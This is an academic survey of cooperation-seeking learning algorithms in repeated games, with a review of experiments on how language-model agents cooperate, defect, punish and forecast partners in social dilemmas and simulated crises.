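M-Qubed, the algorithm that Crandall and Goodrich designed for repeated games, uses a limited budget of losses to look for cooperation. It knows its own payoffs and sees its partner's actions, but it does not know its partner's payoffs. Its state is normally the last joint action, and it works as follows:

1. **Optimistic start.** Every estimate $Q(s,a)$ begins at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving the highest possible payoff forever. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, this is 20.
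2. **Best response.** M-Qubed plays the action with the highest estimate in the current state if that estimate exceeds $v/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving the security level forever. This threshold is 10 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. If no estimate exceeds it, M-Qubed plays the maximin strategy.
3. **Learning.** After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took, using the reward and the value of the new state under its own current policy.
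4. **Caution.** It keeps a running total of how far its payoffs have fallen short of the security level:

$$L(t) = \max\left(0,\; t\,[v - \bar r(t)]\right),$$

where $\bar r(t)$ is its average payoff so far. If $L(t)$ ever reaches a set tolerance, M-Qubed plays the maximin strategy in every later round. (Before then, it chooses at random between the rules in steps 2 and 4. The probability of using the cautious rule is the tenth power of the share of the tolerance already used, which is only 0.1% at half the tolerance and 35% at nine tenths.)

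Because M-Qubed starts with optimistic estimates, it looks for high payoffs before settling for lower ones. When an action pays less than expected, M-Qubed lowers its estimate of that action and moves on to actions and states it has tried less often. It stops when it finds a strategy that pays as much as its highest remaining estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, lasting cooperation is worth 12 and lasting defection 4, so two learners whose estimates fall together reach the value of cooperation long before that of defection. High starting values also protect M-Qubed from action shadowing, in which early failures make cooperation look worthless.

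M-Qubed sets its learning rate so that its estimates should fall to the value of the security level at about the time its losses reach the tolerance. In a game where each player has two actions, the tolerance was between 200 and 400 points. In the stag hunt, a player who cooperates with a constant defector loses 0.5 points a round, so M-Qubed could cooperate for 400 to 800 such rounds before reaching the tolerance.

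The proof that M-Qubed reaches its security level has two cases. If its losses never reach the tolerance $L_{tol}$, they are below $L_{tol}$ by definition. If they do reach it, M-Qubed switches to the maximin strategy, which on average loses nothing further, and the last round before the switch can have added at most $v$. In both cases, its expected average payoff is at least

$$v - \frac{L_{tol}+v}{t},$$

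which approaches $v$ as the game goes on. Over 300,000 rounds of the stag hunt, the shortfall is at most about 0.0013 a round. Against the seer, M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first, and its average payoff reached 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds.

### How early losses become permanent

M-Qubed can't switch back from the maximin strategy, so it can still end up in the mutual defection it was designed to avoid. Suppose its loss tolerance is 200 in a stag hunt and its partner is slow to learn. If M-Qubed cooperates and the partner defects in each of the first 400 rounds, M-Qubed loses 0.5 per round, reaches its tolerance and defects from then on, even if the partner would have cooperated from round 401. A partner that learns from experience will then go back to defecting.

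The order of events matters because earlier gains offset later losses. If the same 400 defections had followed 400 rounds of mutual cooperation, M-Qubed would already have earned 200 points more than its security level, and its recorded loss would be zero.

Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that M-Qubed's own exploration can trigger the switch, because a run of experimental moves may use up the tolerance even when the partner's strategy is fixed and a better reply exists. This becomes extremely unlikely as the tolerance grows, but a larger tolerance also lets an exploiter take more.

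The guarantee does not depend on the switch being permanent. If the tolerance grew with the square root of the number of rounds, the permitted loss per round would still shrink to zero. An agent that had retreated to its maximin strategy could then occasionally try cooperating again, in case its partner had changed.

### Optimism and caution in the experiments

Crandall and Goodrich first paired M-Qubed with copies of itself in ten games. In nine of them, it came close to the payoffs of the Nash bargaining solution. Its lead over four other learners was especially large in the stag hunt, where action shadowing led the others to the safer but less profitable outcome.

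They then removed parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. Replacing the optimistic starting values with random ones did the most harm. Removing the cautious maximin strategy made no measurable difference to how well copies of the algorithm cooperated.

A tournament then compared 17 learning algorithms in twelve games. Each algorithm played itself and every other algorithm for 300,000 rounds per game, and the tournament was repeated to give 50 runs in total. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff at 0.616, ahead of Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, at 0.600.

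In a second, evolutionary tournament, each algorithm began with an equal share of a population. Its share then grew or shrank over 1,000 generations according to its payoffs against the rest. The strongest rival was a satisficing learner, which looks for a payoff that is good enough.

| Game | M-Qubed's average payoff and rank | Satisficing learner's average payoff | M-Qubed's final population share | Satisficing learner's final share |
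|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.620 (3rd) | 0.679 | 33.4% | 66.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.301 (1st) | 0.294 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Chicken | 0.763 (8th) | 0.920 | 35.9% | 64.1% |

M-Qubed narrowly won the ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournament but almost disappeared from the evolutionary one. An algorithm can score well in the ordinary tournament by exploiting weak opponents, but in the evolutionary one those opponents die out, so success depends increasingly on how well an algorithm does with the other survivors.

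M-Qubed's stag hunt score of 0.620 doesn't show that trying to cooperate helped it against this set of opponents. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, but an agent that always defected would have scored at least 0.5, and up to 0.75 with cooperative partners. The tournament included no pure maximin player for a direct comparison.

Powers and colleagues tested a maximin player in a large collection of games of many kinds, with payoffs between −1 and 1. Two maximin players averaged 0.103 each when playing each other, compared with 0.400 for two ordinary Q-learners and 0.496 for two copies of an algorithm designed to coordinate. The maximin players therefore gave up a large part of what they could have earned together.

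Crandall and Goodrich also ran evolutionary tournaments in randomly generated games to measure how much each part of M-Qubed contributed against other algorithms. Without optimism, its average population share would have been close to zero in games where players can gain by cooperating. Without the maximin strategy, its share in pure contests would have halved, a smaller drop than they had expected. Learners that know as little as M-Qubed often can't exploit a partner without a payoff floor, though a seer can.

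Optimism hurt M-Qubed in pure contests, where the total payoff is fixed. In random games of this kind, it did well at first by exploiting weak opponents, but its share fell to zero by about the thousandth generation. Each time it played a stronger algorithm, it lost a small amount while looking for a compromise that didn't exist. An agent should therefore tolerate much less loss when the game is known to be a pure contest.

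### Aiming for a payoff that is good enough

The satisficing learner described in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) follows a much simpler rule. It has an aspiration level, the payoff it currently treats as good enough. If its last payoff was at least that high, it repeats its action, and otherwise it picks an action at random. It then moves its aspiration level slightly towards the payoff it just received. It needs data only on its own actions and payoffs, and doesn't need to be told that it has a partner.

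Two such learners can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without knowing what the other wants. Suppose both start with an aspiration of 1. As long as both aspire to more than 0.6, no outcome satisfies them both, so they keep changing actions, and their aspirations drift down towards the average payoff of about 0.4. Once both aspirations are below 0.6, mutual cooperation satisfies both, while mutual defection, at 0.2, satisfies neither. The first time they both happen to cooperate, they keep cooperating.

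If the learners had started with aspirations of 0.1, they could have settled for mutual defection immediately. High initial expectations are therefore as important here as in M-Qubed. Against a constant defector, the learner's aspiration falls until a payoff of 0.2 is enough, and it then defects permanently.

The satisficing learner reaches its security level in that case, but Crandall and Goodrich show that it can't guarantee this in every game. Their modified version, SALT, occasionally moves its aspirations to levels that have brought high payoffs. It is provably secure against any partner and usually efficient with copies of itself, but it guarantees only what a player can secure without randomising. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, that amount is 0, while a maximin player that randomises averages 0.5.

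### Teaching a partner whose payoffs are known

An agent that knows its partner's payoffs can pick a compromise and insist on it. In 2005, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham introduced Manipulator, which Crandall and Goodrich describe as the only algorithm in their comparison that is secure and cooperates fully with copies of itself in every type of game. Manipulator calculates the Nash bargaining solution and tries to enforce it for a set number of rounds. If the partner doesn't learn to play its part, Manipulator estimates the partner's habits and plays the best response to them. If that earns less than the security level, it falls back on the maximin strategy.

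Manipulator could do without knowing the other player's payoffs in advance if both agents used the opening rounds to communicate their payoffs through their actions. Crandall and Goodrich expect this to work when both agents use Manipulator. With other learners, the agent would probably just respond to their past actions, as in fictitious play, with a maximin strategy as a fallback.

Powers and colleagues later built a successor that starts by trying to teach its partner, using a strategy called Godfather. Godfather selects the outcome with the highest payoff for itself among those that give the partner at least its security level, then plays its own part of that outcome. If the partner doesn't play the other part, Godfather holds the partner to its security level until it complies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selected outcome is mutual cooperation. In Chicken, it is the outcome in which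 the partner always swerves, which gives Godfather 1 and the partner 0.33.

The successor can also demand more than an equal share in the prisoner's dilemma, because it can randomise. If the agent cooperates slightly more than a third of the time, a partner that always cooperates gets slightly more than 0.2 a round and the agent earns nearly 0.87. The threat of punishment can sustain very unequal arrangements as well as fair ones, and an agent that understands its partner's payoffs better can find such arrangements more easily.

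After the lesson, the successor either keeps teaching or switches to the best response it has learned, depending on how well the lesson worked. It keeps monitoring its payoffs and returns to the maximin strategy if its average drops below its security level. In two-player tests lasting 200,000 rounds, it earned more than the other algorithms in nearly every type of game.

No algorithm can avoid every loss. Powers and colleagues describe two possible partners in the prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever, and the other cooperates until the agent first cooperates and then defects forever. The agent must make its first move without knowing which partner it has met, and either move would make one of them defect forever. Powers and colleagues therefore judge a learner only by how well it does after an initial period of exploration.

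### Tit-for-tat in longer games

An agent in a matrix game can see directly whether its partner has cooperated. In a longer game, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over many moves, which an agent must learn to recognise before it can reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) extended tit-for-tat to such games in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*.

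The main test was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a five-by-five grid collecting coins. Each player has its own colour of coin. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Together, they do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

Before meeting a partner, the agent trains two pairs of policies by self-play. In one pair, both players maximise the sum of their rewards, and in the other, each maximises only its own. The agent then plays as follows:

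1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and adds this to a running total.
3. When the total passes a threshold, it calculates how many rounds of selfish play would cost the partner more than it gained, with a safety margin.
4. It plays the selfish policy for that many rounds, clears the total and returns to cooperation.

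In the experiments, the punishment had to lower the partner's payoff by four times its estimated gain from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with a discount factor of 0.9, this margin would lengthen the punishment for one defection from two rounds to six.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this agent with four others in games of 1,000 rounds. One was a strict grim trigger player, which turned selfish forever after any move it did not classify as cooperative. The table leaves out a more lenient grim trigger player, which turned selfish only when the running total passed the threshold. It scored 48 with a copy of itself.

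| Player's average score | With a copy of itself | With a constant cooperator | With a selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant cooperator** | 69 | 69 | −56 |
| **Selfish player** | 2 | 108 | 2 |
| **Deep tit-for-tat** | 63 | 69 | −14 |
| **Strict grim trigger** | 2 | 109 | 2 |

Deep tit-for-tat cooperated almost as well as the unconditional cooperator and lost far less to a selfish partner. Its partners also did better by cooperating, since a selfish player scored only 33 against it while a cooperator scored 66. But it had no guaranteed minimum score, and against a selfish player it scored 16 points less than it would have by being selfish itself.

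The strict grim trigger player was willing to cooperate but behaved almost exactly like a selfish one. Treating every ambiguous move as hostile was enough to destroy cooperation, even between two copies of this player. The copies had learned slightly different versions of cooperation, so each soon made a harmless move that the other interpreted as a defection.

A selfish learner also learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed deep tit-for-tat player, but it exploited an unconditional cooperator. The learner could learn from the tit-for-tat player's punishment because it could avoid being punished by changing its behaviour.

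### When both sides are still learning

Deep tit-for-tat trains its policies before play. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché consider agents that keep learning while they interact. The people or organisations that the agents act for choose the learning algorithms in advance. Clifton and Riché look for a pair of algorithms that leads to a good joint outcome and that neither side would want to replace.

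Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards. It also trains a punishment policy solely to minimise the partner's reward, which is the use of the security level described above. To detect defection, it compares how well the partner's recent actions fit two models, one of a partner learning to maximise the joint reward and a flexible one that can fit any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent punishes for one episode of 20 rounds.

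This test allows for the mistakes a partner makes while still learning to cooperate. Punishment could look like defection, which is how a single misreading can start a long conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Clifton and Riché avoid this by letting agents announce when they are punishing. The other agent then neither retaliates nor learns from what happens during the punishment.

Two of these agents learned to cooperate in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Clifton and Riché also designed an exploiter that simulated the test and defected whenever it expected to go unpunished, but it too ended up cooperating. In the first 4,000 rounds, however, exploiters gained a little. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When both sides chose their algorithms strategically, the side limited to learning tit-for-tat averaged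 −1.23 and the side that could also use exploiters averaged −1.08.

Against a simple selfish learner, the agent kept punishing and both sides earned little. Clifton and Riché consider this the expected drawback of making a credible threat. The result also illustrates that punishment protects an agent only if its partner can work out how to avoid it.

### Punishing without seeing the partner's rewards

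Two methods from 2026 try to do the same with less information. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents can give up some of their own reward to fine each other. To recognise defection, each agent trains a model of which actions by others would hurt it most. It counts another agent's action as defection if the model gives that action a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely.

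The method uses a worst-case model to judge what others have done rather than to predict what they will do. If an agent finds that its partner has behaved differently from this imagined enemy, it has no reason to punish the partner. The comparison also allows smaller punishments for lesser offences. In a game where players could contribute fully, partly or not at all to a common fund, players who gave a small part were fined 70–79% as much as those who gave nothing.

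The agent punishes less often if its fines have not reduced defection. In tests against a constant defector, it imposed many fines at first and then gradually stopped, which limited its losses from punishing a partner that would never change. It rarely fined constant cooperators.

Fines must outweigh what a player gains by not contributing. In a five-player game, each player can contribute 1 to a fund that triples in value and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its contribution and loses the other 0.4, so contributing becomes the better choice if each of the other four players fines a non-contributor more than 0.1. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, fines of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost they tried, while fines of 0.2 did so only when that cost was fairly low.

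In a four-player stag hunt, these agents learned to hunt stags together and earned a combined reward of about 19. When an untrained model replaced the trained one, they earned almost nothing, so the fines had to fall on the right actions. However, the method requires a game where players can fine each other, which the ordinary stag hunt does not allow.

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the method of Morri and colleagues, needs no fines. The agent estimates its partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's position. It learns a model of how the partner responds to each of its actions, and then adds a second term to its own estimate:

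$$Q^C(s,a,o) = Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,Q(s,\hat o(a),a).$$

Here $\hat o(a)$ is the partner's predicted response to $a$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the partner's interests. The second term is what the agent would expect to receive if the two swapped roles. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a second set of values, $Q^D$, for a policy in which the agent tries to do well while making the partner do worse.

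In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, with $\alpha = 1$ and only the current round counted, mutual cooperation has the highest value under $Q^C$, at 6. The highest value under $Q^D$ is 4, for defecting against a cooperator. When the agent follows the second policy, it plays as if the game were a contest for the largest lead. This is close to the assumption behind minimax-Q, but the agent uses the policy only as a punishment.

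To decide when to punish, the agent measures how much each of its partner's actions falls short of what it would expect from a cooperator:

$$G_t = \max\{0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t\},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the shortfall in round $t$. When $G_t$ exceeds a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds, resets $G$ to zero and cooperates again. Because $G$ can't fall below zero, a partner can't build up credit through good behaviour and then spend it on defections, as it could with M-Qubed.

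Morri and colleagues tested this switching agent with a partner that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two PPO learners paired with each other had ended in mutual defection, but a PPO learner paired with the switching agent came to cooperate almost fully, even when the agent was still learning both of its own policies.

| Combined payoff per round | Two PPO learners | PPO with the switching agent | Highest possible |
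|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. The lower number sets the payoff for both, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to name a slightly lower number than the other.

These PPO partners would initially have defected with each other, but they could change. A partner that never changed would exploit the switching agent slightly, because the agent returns to cooperation after every punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma with a security level of 0.2, for example, an agent that cooperated in one round out of ten against a constant defector would average 0.18. This loss is small compared with the benefit of being able to recover from an early misunderstanding, which M-Qubed can't do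 after its switch.

Punishment was less useful when the main difficulty was coordination. Morri and colleagues also tested a game where players pick apples for a reward but must clean a river, unrewarded, for the apples to grow. Players can temporarily disable each other with a "zap". The combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for PPO with the switching agent, and 18 for PPO with the purely cooperative agent. This ranking is uncertain because results varied a lot between the five runs. But the switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the purely cooperative one, which may have lowered the combined reward because a disabled partner can neither clean nor pick.

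### What each learner must know

The methods differ in how much an agent must know about its partner and in whether there is a proof that the agent will reach its security level.

| Learner | What it needs besides its own payoffs | Response to defection | Proven floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Qubed | The partner's actions | Maximin for good once losses reach the tolerance | Yes |
| Satisficing learner | Nothing | Random changes until a payoff is good enough | Only in the SALT version |
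| Manipulator | The partner's actions and payoffs | Best response, then maximin if necessary | Yes |
| Deep tit-for-tat | The partner's actions and rewards, and training in the game beforehand | Selfish play until the partner's gain is gone | No |
| Learning tit-for-tat | The partner's actions and rewards, a model of how a cooperator learns, and announcements of punishment | One episode of minimising the partner's reward | No |
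| Adaptive punishment | The others' actions and a way to fine them | Fines that fit the offence and stop if they don't work | No |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | The partner's actions, and a partner with the same options and a similar ranking of outcomes | A fixed number of hostile rounds | No |

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation can tolerate some differences between the players' payoffs. In one test, Morri and colleagues gave the second player in the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and two copies of the algorithm still learned to cooperate. But if the partner ranked the outcomes differently, the agent would misjudge the partner's interests and might punish it for behaving well.

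Learners that rely on the partner's actual rewards avoid this error but create another problem. Clifton and Riché note that whoever deploys an agent may gain by misrepresenting the agent's rewards, since the other side uses them to decide what counts as cooperation. An agent that overstated its interest in one outcome could shift the agreed policy in its own favour, and would then punish its partner for refusing unfair terms.

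## Whether language-model agents expect the worst of one another

The worst-case assumption in minimax-Q is written in its code, but a language model learns from large amounts of text and has no such rule to inspect. To look for a similar assumption, researchers can ask the model to forecast what its partner will do. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they write their choice, and researchers can read it.

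Defection alone is not evidence that a model expected the worst, because greed or a correct forecast could lead to the same choice. To show that a worst-case assumption caused the defection, a study has to do three things:

1. It measures what the model expects of its partner, or changes it.
2. It shows that the model's action follows from the expectation.
3. It shows that the expectation was wrong, or came true only because of the model's action.

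### Free-riding on others' cooperation

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often cooperated less than other models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds together. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the agents shared it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or fine each other.

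The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and the others between 9.2 and 12.6. Most models played five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest setting each played only once.

An agent that contributes nothing may be greedy or afraid. With all seven agents in one group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it gives, whatever the others do. Rewards and fines aside, keeping the tokens is both the most profitable choice in a single round and the safest.

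The explanation o1-mini gave for one such choice suggests greed. It wrote that the others had been contributing about 10 tokens each and that it would earn most by contributing nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into categories. Agents whose cooperation declined over time were 28 percentage points more likely to mention free-riding than those whose cooperation grew. The prompts asked for reasons but not forecasts, so the study doesn't meet the first requirement.

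### A bad reputation and a generous partner

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, both changed and measured expectations. Their models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma that paid 5 each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 7 and its partner 2. Before the game, each model learned that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it.

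The partner was actually a script, and its reputation was unrelated to how it played. The generous script always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. The extortionate script cooperated just enough to encourage the model to cooperate, but often exploited it. The partner also had a face that showed different emotions. In every round, the model rated how likely the partner was to cooperate.

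Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, each played 180 games. They cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners that had a good reputation and 42% with partners that had a bad one. The partner's conduct mattered more. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with the generous script and 18% with the extortionate one, whereas a strict worst-case player would have defected against both.

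The relation between expectations and actions is clearest in the last round. The figures below are for games with the generous script, averaged over the facial expressions. Expectations range from 0, for a partner that seems certain to defect, to 1.

| Model | Expectation, unknown reputation | Cooperation, unknown reputation | Expectation, bad reputation | Cooperation, bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
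| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 98% | 0.45 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 67% | 0.57 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0% | 0.25 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90 of its games with the generous script, even when it expected cooperation. With no later rounds to consider, defection scored higher whatever the partner did, so greed is enough to explain this. The competitive people in Kelley and Stahelski's account believed that most others were like them, but GPT-5.2 defected without expecting its partner to do the same.

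GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, fits the pessimistic pattern better. It defected mainly when told that its partner was competitive, whereas greed would have led it to defect whichever reputation the partner had. In one game, the partner played generously despite a bad reputation, but GPT-4o wrote that it expected the partner to switch to defection and would itself defect "to protect my points".

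This expectation was wrong about steady cooperation, which the script always rewarded. But when GPT-4o defected, the script could defect in return, which would have seemed to confirm the bad reputation. This comes close to a self-fulfilling assumption, but the reputation may have affected GPT-4o's choices other than through its forecast, for example if the model treats competitive partners as less deserving. GPT-4o was also acting on false information about its partner, and with no information it came to expect cooperation.

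Some other models corrected the false reputation more easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically defected at first against a generous partner with a bad reputation, but soon switched to cooperation. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two models with publicly available weights, rarely cooperated with partners who had a bad reputation, even generous ones. However, de Melo and colleagues ran only five games per condition with these two models.

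### Stag hunts and one-word messages

Greed cannot explain defection in a stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents that could not communicate never cooperated in this game, except in groups of models from the same family, which cooperated 52.2% of the time. When each agent in these same-family groups could send a single word before choosing, most commonly "stag", cooperation rose to 100%.

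These results rule out a strict worst-case rule for the groups from one family, because a player following that rule would never have hunted stag, whatever the messages. The failures without communication are harder to interpret, because the study infers poor coordination from the agents' choices rather than their expectations. An agent that hunted hare may have correctly predicted that the others would do so, rather than assumed the worst.

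In a larger group, even moderate doubt is enough to prevent cooperation. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which stag pays 10 if all four players choose it and otherwise nothing, while hare always pays 3. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if there is a more than 30% chance that all three others will hunt it too. If they choose independently, each must be more than about 67% likely to cooperate. A model that thought each was 60% likely to cooperate would hunt hare, even though that estimate is far from a worst-case assumption.

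### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Before acting each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action and announced an intention. The action they then chose could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

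| Model | Average error in forecasts | Direction of error | Average action, no deadline | Average action, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Overestimated aggression by 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Overestimated aggression by 55 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Underestimated aggression by 43 | 78 | 200 |

Only Gemini substantially overestimated its opponents' aggression. Payne suggests this may explain Gemini's aggressive responses, but Claude's forecasts were almost unbiased and its actions were just as aggressive on average. Gemini was also far from assuming the worst, which would have meant predicting strategic nuclear war on every turn.

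GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when there was a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn and wrote that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat". It was reacting to a loss it would have suffered under the rules of the game even if its opponent had done nothing more.

In one scenario, the instructions supplied the worst case by telling each leader that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Claude opened one of these games by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence was only moderately reliable. In another, Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. By Gemini's account, its opponent had already issued three final warnings and was using nuclear weapons on an increasing scale, so Gemini had some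 reason to expect an attack.

This scenario does not isolate the effect of pessimism, because a 15-turn deadline and a promised advantage for striking first gave the models reasons to attack besides fear. A cleaner test would change only the warning.

### Recovery after a betrayal

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that Gemini Pro could resume cooperation after a betrayal, which a strict worst-case player would not do. In their game, two agents repeatedly chose how much of a product to sell, and the price fell as total sales rose. Each agent earned 28.1 per round when both sold 3.75 units, compared with 25 at the equilibrium of 5 units each.

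By the fifth round, the agents had settled on sales of 3.75 each. The experimenters then made one agent raise its sales to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The other agent gave up a little profit to retaliate, raising its own sales to 5, slightly above its most profitable level. When the experimenters cut the first agent's sales to 2.5, which they call an apology, the other agent returned to 3.75. A strict worst-case player would have sold nothing throughout, since an opponent could flood the market and turn any sale into a loss.

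However, the agent may have been following instructions. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print is for a related bidding game. It describes the benefits of low bids and includes instructions to match them and punish exploitation. They also calculate the agent's "trust" from the amounts it sells, so it is not separate evidence of what the agent expected. They do not report how often they repeated the test.

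Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied verbal apologies in *From Apology to Action*. They created 8,640 separate prisoner's dilemma scenarios, each starting from a given result of an earlier round. Two copies of the same model decided whether to apologise, saw each other's decision and then chose whether to cooperate. In some scenarios, an apology could include compensation, which moved part of the other player's penalty to the apologiser.

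When only one player had defected, apologies that came with compensation restored mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Mistral apologised after being exploited but continued to defect, even when its opponent cooperated. This could reflect lasting distrust or greed. Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't ask the models what they expected the other player to do next, only why they apologised.

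### Cooperation that goes too far

Some models cooperate far more than a typical person would, let alone a player who assumes the worst of others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people, who cooperate 20–50% of the time across studies of the prisoner's dilemma. Every model fell outside this range, either cooperating much more or not cooperating at all.

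Models can also be less sensitive than people to whether a partner can reciprocate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Among the models, Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

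A model's cooperation rate alone does not prove that it trusts or fears its partner. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. As the second player, it kept cooperating even after the first had defected. It already knew the first player's move, so its cooperation did not depend on an overly hopeful prediction. De Melo's team used the same version of GPT-4o and found it the least cooperative of their three older models, so the same model can seem very generous in one experiment and suspicious in another.

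Too much cooperation can harm a model. Payne describes an earlier tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them against hostile opponents. Arumugam and colleagues found that two small models became too cooperative and easier to exploit after training on examples of expert play. Further training with a penalty for being exploited corrected this.

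### Do written reasons cause the action?

A model's written reasons may not be what determined its choice. De Melo's team tested the older models on a harmony game, in which cooperating yields 8 or 7, depending on what the partner does, and defecting yields 7 or 3. Cooperation is better whatever the partner does, but these models chose it only about 60% of the time. In one game against a competitive partner, GPT-4o wrote that defecting was probably "safer". A worst-case player would have cooperated, because the lowest possible result is 7 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Cautious language is therefore weak evidence of a worst-case calculation. The newer reasoning models cooperated in every round of this game at their normal settings, which is evidence that extended reasoning does not generally lead to defection.

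Models can also reason in similar ways and act in opposite ways. In one of the crisis games, Claude described the fear spiral, writing that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and reduced its aggression. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but chose multiple nuclear strikes because backing down would look weak to its rivals.

de Melo and colleagues warn that a model's explanations may be rationalisations of choices it has already made. Asking for explanations may also change what a model does, so they kept the games with explanations separate when testing the older models. Written reasons are useful for finding possible causes, but showing that a forecast caused an action requires changing the forecast and seeing whether the action changes too.

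### An experiment that would settle it

Few of these studies measured expectations, and none tested the whole sequence from a model's expectation to its partner's reply.

| Study | Did it measure or change expectations? | Did actions follow them? | Were they wrong or self-fulfilling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Melo and colleagues | Both | In some models | Wrong about generous partners, possibly self-fulfilling |
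| Payne | Measured them every turn | Unclear, because other motives were present | Often wrong, in both directions |
| *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* | Probably changed them through messages | Cooperation rose with messages | Not tested |
| Yao and colleagues | Inferred them from actions | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | No | Not tested | Not tested |
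| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No, only collected reasons | Not tested | Not tested |

Parts of a suitable method already exist. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares models' stated beliefs with their behaviour in a trust game, and gives some agents beliefs that differ from their own. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses two stag hunts with different belief thresholds. One is Crandall and Goodrich's game with every payoff multiplied by four, which leaves its threshold at 2/3. In the other, each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone, so its threshold is 3/4.

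An experiment could combine these elements as follows:

1. **Check understanding.** The researchers first give each model a harmony game, to make sure that it can compare the payoffs.
2. **Change the expectation.** Two copies of the model then play a repeated stag hunt without knowing when it will end. At random, one copy learns either that its partner has usually cooperated or that it has usually defected. Nothing else differs between the two groups.
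3. **Measure it.** Before each move, the researchers ask a duplicate of the conversation for the probability that the partner will cooperate. Using a duplicate prevents the question from affecting the game.
4. **Compare it with the action.** A model that forecasts a 70% chance of cooperation should hunt stag in the first game but may not do so in the second. If it defects in the first game while forecasting 90%, it is giving the worst case a weight of more than 0.26 or not acting on its forecast.
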